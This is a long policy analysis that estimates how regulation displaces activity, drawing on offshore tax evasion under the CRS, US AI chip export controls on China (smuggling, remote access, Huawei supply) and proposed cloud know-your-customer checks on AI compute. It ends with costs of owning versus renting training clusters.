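The two percentages are compatible, because one covers the world and the other a single country. They correspond to displacement rates of about 0.25 and 0.09. The British figure is safer, because London attracts an unusual amount of foreign money and may be a poor guide to other cities. But even the British amount is uncertain, because the registry gave a price for only 36 percent of purchases and the 2022 study had to predict the rest. The study's estimate was worth less than $30 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

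A house is harder to sell than a bond, and the owner has to maintain it and may owe British taxes on it. These drawbacks may explain why most of the money went elsewhere. A developer that buys its own cluster because a rule covers only rented chips would similarly accept more cost and delay in return for privacy.

Governments have been slow to close the gap. By January 2026, 50 countries had committed to exchanging information on property and 75 to exchanging it on crypto-assets. They expect the first exchanges in 2028, fourteen years after the OECD published the original standard.

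Evaders can also keep their money in a bank that reports and change how the rules classify them. The CRS requires banks to identify the owners of companies that mainly hold investments, but not of companies that do ordinary business. Customers declare which kind of company they have, and a bank that wants to keep a customer has little reason to object. Related account holders can divide an account until each share falls below a reporting threshold, much as a developer might split a training run. Some people buy another citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000, so that the bank sends its report to the wrong government.

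Responsibility for reporting can shift too. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, analysed leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. For 81 percent of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held there, someone other than the bank had the duty to report, such as an investment fund or a trust company. Clients controlled some of these firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves. A cloud rule that let resellers vouch for their own customers could have the same weakness.

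### How much wealth is still hidden

Offshore wealth did not fall, so the campaign achieved nothing by the test that police apply to crime. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025) found in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* that offshore wealth stayed roughly constant as a share of the world economy. Switzerland's share of offshore wealth declined, while those of Asian financial centres, the United Kingdom and the United States grew.

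Tax authorities can see far more offshore wealth than before, though. Researchers working with the Danish tax administration estimated that automatic exchange closed about 70 percent of the country's offshore tax gap. Parrinello describes this as a threefold reduction in the wealth that escapes the authorities, so if more than 90 percent was hidden before, about 30 percent still is. The estimate covers Danish financial wealth worldwide, so most of the money cannot simply have moved to countries outside the standard. But it excludes property, so an evader who sold shares to buy a house would count towards the improvement.

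Denmark may also have done better than most countries. Parrinello estimates that the wealth reported from havens is about 40 percent below what their banks hold for foreign households. Boas and colleagues had earlier put the shortfall at 30 percent or more, using five countries with suitable data. The gap could be larger because some of those countries counted joint accounts twice. Shell companies cause much of the difficulty. Tax authorities could match 82 to 96 percent of accounts in an individual's own name to a taxpayer, but in Denmark and Britain they could identify the owners of only 60 percent of the companies that exist mainly to hold investments.

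The newest evidence comes from Norway, where officials record every bank transfer across the border. In *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) examined people who were becoming rich rather than those who already had money offshore. Before 2013, a household that climbed from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top 0.1 percent became more likely to move a lot of money to a haven. Its yearly chance of doing so went up by nearly 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.05 points afterwards. Households' tax payments also fell by about 7 percent when they sent a large sum to a haven before 2013, which suggests that many were hiding it. Afterwards, the drop was less than 1 percent and could have been due to chance.

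Newly rich Norwegians do not seem to have switched to sending the money through holding companies. More of them set up such companies after 2013, but transfers to havens through the companies also became less common. The study provides less evidence about displacement to other countries, because it leaves the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates out of both its list of havens and its comparison group. Money sent straight to those three countries would not appear in either.

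### Why computing power moves differently

Casi and colleagues call deposits "highly mobile" and assume that owners can wait until a haven passes its law and then move the money at short notice. The receiving bank only has to add a number to a ledger, whereas a large training run needs installed chips and a power supply. The CRS treats physical businesses more leniently, partly on the theory that a company with staff and premises is harder to relocate. A chip shortage could also keep some training from moving at all.

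Remote access makes moving training more like moving bank deposits, because a developer could switch to a foreign provider with spare capacity in days. Bank deposits are a reasonable guide to that switch, but buying property is a better guide to building a cluster.

Tax evaders also had a stronger motive to move than most cloud customers would, since a bank's report could expose them to years of back taxes, penalties and sometimes prosecution. Yet most left their deposits in place after the first treaties.

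Economists could track where the money went only because banks in 41 countries, including the United States and many havens, already reported their total foreign deposits to the Bank for International Settlements. Governments have no comparable statistics on rented computing power.

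## Chip export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The largest known displacement of computing power followed US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies bought weaker chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the rules, used more Chinese-made chips, smuggled in banned ones and rented machines abroad. Researchers have estimated the size of each route, which makes it possible to calculate a rough displacement rate.

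### How the rules changed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits, so the company made two chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese firms bought roughly 237,000 A800s and H800s in a year. The first round of controls therefore did little to reduce Chinese firms' computing power.

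Commerce restricted both chips in October 2023 and set much stricter limits on arithmetic performance, which US rules express as total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 percent of the arithmetic performance of the company's H200. But its ample memory bandwidth made it good at inference, which means running a finished model for users.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI.

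The United States partly reopened the trade in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to export the H200 and comparable chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, written before the reopening by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rates the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20. To export these chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report from October 2026, companies must show that the sales do not disadvantage American buyers. Chinese customers must adopt compliance procedures and submit the chips for independent testing in the United States.

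Few chips followed. According to Lohn (2026), the Commerce Secretary told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any. Lohn thinks Beijing is promoting its own chip industry even if that causes shortages. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November. Since mid-2025, Beijing has chosen to forgo some purchases, which makes displacement harder to measure. It may have done so in response to the American controls, but it might have wanted a domestic industry even without them.

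### Where China's computing power came from

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, wherever it was:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million | Sales data and company filings |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.10 million | Reported shipments, converted by performance |
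| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million | An earlier estimate for 2024 and a simulation for 2025 |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 0.60 to 1.80 million | Simulation based on known clusters abroad |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The simulations use the Monte Carlo method. An analyst gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, and a computer picks one value at random from each range and calculates the total. ChinaTalk repeated this 200,000 times for the smuggled chips. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is, provided the ranges were sensible.

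A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for the work they do. It also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, although its author admits to a lot of guesswork. A reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One H100 has a peak speed of about one petaflop, so that is roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The match is encouraging, but the conversion from petaflops to H100s depends on the number format in which the official measured performance.

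A count of chips hides much of what the controls did, because it ignores how powerful each chip is. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. The chip counts behind ChinaTalk's estimate add up to a similar total, about 4.8 million inside China, but those chips average less than 40 percent of an H100's arithmetic power.

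Counting chips in H100-equivalents is also biased, because it measures arithmetic performance but not memory. ChinaTalk counts an H20 as only 0.15 of an H100, even though it considers the H20 arguably better for inference. The 2.8 million figure therefore somewhat understates China's capacity to run models, and is a better guide to its capacity to train them.

Redesigned chips make up about 400,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on one of these chips, the H20, and got around 220,000 H100-equivalents at about $80,000 each. The full-performance chips in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists had a list price of roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent. A company that stayed within the law by buying H20s to train models therefore paid three to five times that list price for the same computing power.

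Huawei accounts for about 0.70 million of the 0.90 million H100-equivalents made in China, but it has had trouble producing enough chips. According to Epoch AI, it reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally. The main obstacle now is a shortage of advanced memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei's 2026 output will amount to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as their makers promise.

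Some of this domestic supply came from abroad. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, breached the controls by supplying Huawei with about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing. RAND estimates that these dies are equivalent to roughly a million H100s, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of Huawei's chips. The two sources may calculate H100 equivalents differently, and Huawei may not have used every die. Either way, much of what looks like Chinese production replacing American chips seems to have resulted from a failure to enforce the controls.

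### How much was smuggled

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure combines estimates for 2024 and 2025. For 2024, it used the Center for a New American Security's (CNAS) median estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100. For 2025, it used its own simulation, which gave 312,000 H100-equivalents. The simulation's earlier result was 240,000, before American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of equipment. That case raised the 2025 estimate by almost a third, and another might do the same.

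Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled computing power in two ways. One started with a list of banned chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted towards China or unaccounted for, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The researchers then adjusted for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, chips that might never have reached China, and cases that nobody had noticed. Their central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, so each confirmed chip represents four smuggled chips. It would represent ten if the detection rate were 10 percent, and 1.25 if it were 80 percent. The median estimate from this method was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

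The other approach started from the buyers' side, using reporters' counts of sellers of banned chips in China and sales figures for some of them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each handled, added an allowance for buyers who did not use these sellers, and got about 700,000. Combining the two approaches gives a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

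That is almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's figure, but the two estimates differ more on how powerful the chips were than on how many there were (466,000 against 378,000). Epoch AI thinks around half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. The estimates are also not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. A mistake in the CNAS estimate could therefore affect all three.

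Customs data provide a separate check, using the mirror statistics that revealed rerouting to Russia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At the list prices above, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a fifth to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate, from Malaysia alone. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries sometimes differ in how they classify the same goods and treat goods in transit.

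*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer and far higher estimate, that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. Grunewald reports that the Supermicro servers, which Epoch AI counts as 141,000 H100-equivalents, would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts could power as many as 2 million H100-equivalents, though fewer if many of the chips were older and less efficient. Part of the difference between the estimates may be timing, because the 1.5-gigawatt figure dates from December 2026 and Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025.

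It is unclear how much smuggling the H20 restriction caused between April and July 2025, because there is no reliable figure for smuggling just before it began. Chinese companies had been buying H20s with the computing power of about 45,000 H100s a quarter. While the restriction was in force, smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough to replace a quarter's H20 purchases. But Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers were already moving about 50,000 H100-equivalents a quarter at the end of 2024, so much of the smuggling during the restriction might have happened without it.

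Smuggled chips were also worse value than legally bought chips with the same specifications. Epoch AI notes that they could sell for 50 to 100 percent above the list price, while Russian importers paid a premium of 25 percent for Western brands. Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers could repair one.

### Renting abroad

Renting chips carried less legal risk for Chinese firms. Until a rule of November 2026 restricted the practice, a Chinese company could generally use banned chips in another country if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The US government knew little about how much computing power Chinese firms rented this way. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, describes how Commerce officials started listing the countries where Chinese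 firms rented chips. They began shortly after the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American systems.

The best-documented chip rental company is Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is over three times the number of H200s that have entered China under the new licences. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, so the rental arrangement was close to ownership.

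Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, found about 86,000 of the chips and could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch AI lists the same 50,000 chips as possible smuggling, but if they were in Malaysian data centres all along, they should be counted as remote access instead. An analyst who adds one researcher's estimate of smuggling to another's estimate of remote access could therefore count them twice.

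ChinaTalk built its remote estimate from clusters like these. The largest uncertainty concerns a site in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also assigned ranges to Tencent's and Alibaba's projects across Southeast Asia. It gave a narrow range to the facilities of INF Tech, a smaller firm, because the number of chips there is confirmed. ChinaTalk then added data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered clusters. That gave the median of 1.03 million and the range of 0.6 to 1.8 million.

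Even that range may be too narrow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, and the upper bound is the most of that capacity that Chinese customers could conceivably be using. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

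In October 2026, a month before the rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress forecast that Chinese firms' remote access to computing power would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. Total Chinese computing power would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, so the rented share would grow from about 22 percent to 32 percent.

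### Whether rented chips can train large models

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented pool for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between distant machines. If that were right, displacement into foreign data centres would matter much less for the most advanced models than the figure of 1.03 million suggests.

A reader disagreed in a comment under the article, and the reader has the better argument about a single data centre. Delay between chips slows a training run, so if the chips are all in one building in Johor, it makes little difference that the engineers instructing them are in Beijing. Latency would be a serious obstacle only if a developer tried to join clusters in several countries into one run.

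The reader thought that Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad were a bigger barrier. Developers may have found ways to deal with those limits too. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home. The Malaysian government was still checking the report at the time. According to Stanciuc, a senior White House official also accused Moonshot of using restricted chips remotely through a company in Thailand, but the accusation does not establish which chips trained Kimi K3.

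The size of each cluster may limit large training runs, but the location of the chips probably does not. A million H100-equivalents spread over dozens of sites cannot all work on one model with ordinary methods. But 25,000 H100s could reach the former US reporting threshold in about four months, and that is only a fortieth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the capacity used remotely. Chinese companies therefore rent enough to train large models abroad if a few of the clusters are reasonably big. How much of the capacity they use for training rather than for serving customers is unknown.

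### A displacement rate for the chip controls

The activity that the controls removed is the difference between what Chinese companies would have bought without them and what they bought legally. The activity that reappeared is what they smuggled or used remotely. All quantities are in H100-equivalents:

displacement rate = (smuggled + remote) ÷ (purchases without controls − legal purchases)

Suppose that China would have bought 4 million without the controls. With ChinaTalk's medians:

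1. The controls removed 4 − 0.46 = 3.54 million.
2. Smuggling and remote access supplied 0.45 + 1.03 = 1.48 million.
3. The displacement rate is 1.48 ÷ 3.54, or about 42 percent.

On these numbers the controls left Chinese developers with about 2 million fewer H100-equivalents of foreign computing power than they would have had. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about purchases and about what to count as displacement:

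| What counts as displaced | 2.5 million purchases | 4 million purchases | 6 million purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips and all remote access | 72% | 42% | 27% |
| Smuggled chips and half of remote access | 47% | 27% | 17% |
| Smuggled chips only | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| Smuggled chips, all remote access and all Chinese-made chips | 117% | 67% | 43% |

The top row is an upper estimate of how far foreign chips reached China by other routes, because it counts every chip that Chinese firms use abroad as a result of the controls. Many companies rent computing power for unrelated reasons. ByteDance, for example, has TikTok users worldwide and would want machines near them even without the controls. If half of the renting would have happened anyway, the rate with purchases of 4 million falls from 42 to 27 percent.

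Counting Chinese-made chips would raise the rate instead. The sanctions studies counted a switch to other suppliers as displacement, and by that standard any Huawei chip that exists because of the controls should count too. Counting all of them would overstate displacement, though, because China would have had a chip industry without the controls. It would also give a rate of 117 percent at the lowest level of purchases, which would mean that the controls increased China's computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Chan's testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, were short of computing power. If RAND is right about the TSMC dies, however, much of Huawei's 0.70 million should count as foreign supply that got past the controls. Adding the full 0.70 million to the top row gives a rate of 62 percent for purchases of 4 million.

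### What China would have bought

The assumption about purchases affects the result more than any other single input. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling median with Epoch AI's larger one raises the middle estimate only from 42 to 48 percent. Using the ends of ChinaTalk's range for remote access gives 30 and 64 percent. Varying purchases between 2.5 and 6 million gives 27 and 72 percent, though both of those limits are only assumptions. Investigators may eventually find out how many chips are in Johor, but they cannot observe how many Alibaba would have ordered without controls.

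Spending gives a rough lower estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. At list prices, the $18 billion spent on H20s would have bought 0.7 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents of unrestricted chips. Adding the other legal purchases, the smuggled chips and the rented ones brings the total to between 2.4 and 2.9 million. The assumed 2.5 million is therefore about what Chinese companies could have had for the money they actually spent on foreign computing power. They would probably have bought more, because cheaper chips attract more buyers and some of the money that went to Huawei would have gone to Nvidia.

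At the high end, 6 million H100-equivalents would be 30 percent of everything the leading chip designers had sold worldwide, and would have cost $90 billion to $150 billion. Chan points out that limited capital also holds Chinese labs back. Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders, planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Buying 6 million would also have taken chips from American customers when supply was tight, and raised prices for everyone. A figure closer to 4 million seems more likely, though Beijing could have kept it lower if it was determined to favour its own industry.

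Estimates of the combined share of China's computing power that comes from smuggled and rented chips are a little less uncertain than estimates for each source. ChinaTalk's medians imply a combined share of 52 percent, and Grunewald, writing seven months later, puts it at almost half. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a scenario study from December 2026, calculates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead in 2027 from six times China's computing power to twelve. If American capacity is the same in both scenarios, these three sources would provide half of China's total. These shares are not displacement rates, because a country could get half of its computing power through smuggling and foreign clouds and still have much less than it would have bought freely.

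A cumulative total also hides delay, because it counts a chip that arrives in 2025 the same as one that arrived in 2023. A developer that waits two years for its chips falls far behind. ChinaTalk assumes that significant smuggling began only in 2024, because until late 2023 Chinese firms could buy chips almost as good as the banned ones.

Developers can also respond by finding ways to use less computing power. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in computing power for training at about sixteen to one, but finds that the best Chinese models are only around six and a half months behind. It attributes much of China's ability to keep up to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, sometimes a competitor's. The Chinese government has rejected American accusations that Chinese companies do this aggressively and maliciously. If the controls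 encouraged distillation, they shifted some development from one training method to another, a change that counting chips would not detect.

### Users moved into the cloud

The chip controls covered hardware sales but not most foreign cloud services, so they pushed Chinese developers towards renting chips. A check on cloud customers would push developers the other way, towards owning them. The Chinese case shows that well-funded developers will change how they get computing power when a rule denies them chips they badly want. It does not show how many would leave a cloud provider to avoid identifying themselves, because a customer check by itself takes away only their anonymity, not their access to chips.

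Renting abroad was also fairly easy. A company like Megaspeed could buy the chips from Nvidia and install them, and the Chinese customer needed only a contract and an internet connection. A developer that wanted to leave the cloud would have to buy and install chips itself. For Chinese developers, who cannot freely buy the best chips, that would mean competing for smuggled ones at up to twice the list price or for Huawei's limited output. An American company could order from Nvidia, so the same customer check might drive it out of the cloud more easily if it had a motive to leave.

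## Cloud customer checks and the option of owning a cluster

Nobody has measured how customers react to an identity check on rented computing power, because the United States has debated a general requirement since 2021 without completing it. Any estimate has to start from what the check would require, who rents now, and what it would cost them to stop renting.

### What a provider would check

Egan and Heim modelled their 2023 scheme on the rules for banks. A cloud provider would investigate any customer whose chip-hours put it on course to pass a set amount of computation. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of customers would have reached that threshold. Officials would review it regularly, and might lower it as developers learned to train equally capable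 models with less computation.

Providers usually hear about orders this large well in advance, because chips are scarce and contracts worth tens of millions of dollars go through sales staff. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim propose warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the check. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a customer running 25,000 H100s would trigger those warnings after about 58 and 93 days and reach the threshold after 116.

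Chip-hours include failed experiments and trial runs as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim note that total use can be two to four times that of the final run, so a customer could reach 10²⁶ even if the final run used only a quarter of that.

The customer would give the provider its registration documents, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also describe in general terms what the computing power was for and name anyone it sublet to. The provider would keep these records and report only customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than today's best models use. The provider would refuse service to companies on the Entity List unless they had a licence. If the government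 later made safety standards compulsory, the provider could also check whether customers met them.

The history of bank reporting suggests that cloud customers would react more to enforcement than to the law. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and according to Egan and Heim, so did evasion by customers. A cloud rule might similarly displace little training in its first years because providers apply it loosely.

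### The American rules so far

President Trump ordered the first version of these checks in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks, directing the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The work stalled early in the Biden administration amid industry opposition, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024).

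Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to the 2021 order and to parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The law firm Blank Rome divides it into three requirements and powers:

1. Cloud providers and their foreign resellers would run a written programme for identifying customers.
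2. Commerce could restrict or ban service to particular foreign customers or countries.
3. Providers and resellers would report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The training reports, as Allison and Triolo describe them, would have gone beyond the customer's identity to cover the expected amount of computation, the start and finish dates, details of the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches. A provider cannot see most of this, so it would have to rely on what customers told it. Developers might well object to these questions more than to a request for registration documents.

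The reports concerned only foreign customers, so an American company could have trained a model of any size in an American cloud without triggering a report. The rule probably had this limit because it relied on emergency powers meant for foreign threats. Egan and Heim had wanted a wider scheme that might also cover a company's in-house computing power, but they expected this to require a new presidential order.

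Commerce intended to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but that December The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described it as a proposal. The 2023 order, one of the rule's two foundations, was revoked in January 2025. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not enacted. In June 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill to require similar checks, which suggests that Commerce had still not finished the rule.

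The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which reopened sales of the H200 to China in January, requires licence applicants to certify that the buyer will screen its customers and block unauthorised remote users. Applicants must also list remote users who are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. These requirements apply to whoever owns the chips, so they cover private clusters that a cloud rule would miss, but only for the few chips sold under these licences.

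Two bills would go further. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that carrying out the bill would require more customer checks. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

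Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026, but they describe it differently. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes it as allowing providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily. Existing law generally prevents them from giving customers' records to the government, so a company that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. In the same release, Moolenaar said the bill would require providers to verify users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) cites the bill's text for a requirement to find out whether certain foreign entities are training models in American data centres. The bill could both allow voluntary reporting and require these checks. It had no number at the end of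 June, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

Commerce has meanwhile restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, in a regulation that Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, discusses.

### Who owns and who rents

A cloud check can displace only developers who use the cloud. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent of these chips' computing power. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.

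These owners use much of their capacity themselves, so a check on cloud customers would never have seen it:

| Developer | Main source of computing power | Effect of a cloud check |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, xAI | Their own chips | None on training they do in-house |
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Its providers would have to check it |
| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Google and Amazon | Its providers would have to check it |
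| Smaller developers | Often rented | Depends on the threshold |

The rule does not cover training by Google, Meta or xAI on their own chips, which is a gap in coverage rather than displacement. The size of the gap is unknown because a company's share of the world's chips does not show how much of its capacity it uses for training. Google uses some of its chips to run its own products and rents others to Anthropic, so one building could contain both monitored and unmonitored work.

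OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the cloud, but an identity check gives them little reason to, because their providers already know who they are. Most leading developers in democracies had also agreed to share information about training with the US government, according to Allison and Triolo. Both companies have had notice since 2021 that some kind of customer check might come, yet Epoch AI reports that they still acquired almost all their computing power from cloud companies. This is only weak evidence of how they would react to a broader rule, since the 2024 proposal would not have required reports on American customers.

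The customers most likely to leave are therefore those with something to lose from being identified, such as a company on the Entity List or a foreign developer that does not want the US government to know its plans. Some will be unable to afford a cluster, and others will be unable to buy the chips.

### The price of leaving

A developer training one model with 10²⁶ operations on 25,000 H100s needs about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $174 million.

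To own the same cluster, the developer would have to buy all of the chips and find somewhere to run them. The chip price in this example is the middle of the $15,000 to $25,000 list-price range in the smuggling cases of the previous section. The other prices are round-number assumptions:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 × $20,000 | $500 million |
| Servers, network and storage | 40% of the cost of the chips | $200 million |
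| Building, cooling and power connection | 35 megawatts × $10 million | $350 million |
| **Total before training starts** | | **$1,050 million** |
| Electricity | 35 megawatts all year at $80 per megawatt-hour | $25 million a year |
| Staff and repairs | | $35 million a year |

The check itself costs very little by comparison. If answering the provider's questions costs $1 million in lawyers' and staff time, which is probably an overestimate, that adds 0.6 percent to the rental bill. To avoid the check by buying a cluster, the developer would need six times the cost of the rented run upfront.

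The calculation is different for a developer with steady work for its chips, because it can use the cluster for years. Owning the cluster costs about $305 million a year, with the cost of the equipment spread over four years and the building over 20. That total includes about $50 million a year for financing, as well as electricity, staff and repairs. Renting the same cluster continuously would cost $548 million a year, so owning is cheaper if the developer keeps the chips busy more than about 56 percent of the time.

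That break-even point depends heavily on the rent. A large customer that negotiates a price of $1.50 an hour would have to keep its own chips busy 93 percent of the time to save money by owning them. At $4 an hour, 35 percent would be enough.

This makes displacement hard to measure. Busy developers have good reasons to buy clusters regardless of the rules, and some will do so soon after a check takes effect. The check would rarely be the cause, because at $2.50 an hour, paperwork costing $1 million a year moves the break-even point by only 0.2 percentage points.

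A customer that the provider would refuse would have to pay $1 billion or give up the project. A company might also choose to own a cluster to avoid disclosing its plans. If it thought that reporting them would cost it $300 million in lost trade secrets, owning might look worthwhile even for a single run, especially if it could sell the chips afterwards. A loss that large seems unlikely if the government keeps the information confidential, as it is supposed to, but companies may not trust it to do so.

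Building a cluster also takes time. A developer that finds an empty factory with spare electricity might be training within months, but a new site that needs its own grid connection can take years, during which the developer's competitors will keep growing.

A developer can avoid most of the $350 million and much of the delay by buying chips and installing them in a hall leased from a data-centre landlord. The landlord supplies power and cooling but doesn't bill by the chip-hour, so it wouldn't have the usage records that Egan and Heim's scheme relies on. A regulator worried about displacement should probably watch leased halls more closely than newly built data centres.

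Leaving the cloud is much harder for the largest customers. A developer would need 40 clusters of this size, costing about $42 billion, to replace each million H100-equivalents it rents.

### What outsiders can see of an owned cluster

A regulator that loses the provider's records may still be able to detect the cluster. The 25,000 H100s would draw about 35 megawatts, enough for nearly 30,000 average American homes. The electricity company would know about that demand before construction began, and satellite images would show the building, its cooling equipment and probably a new substation.

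But 35 megawatts is not unusual for a data centre. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they consider enough for a large training run. Only a minority contained specialised AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. A satellite cannot distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers inside a building. Newer chips also need less power for the same work. At the ratio implied by the smuggled Supermicro servers, a cluster with the same computing power would need about 18 megawatts.

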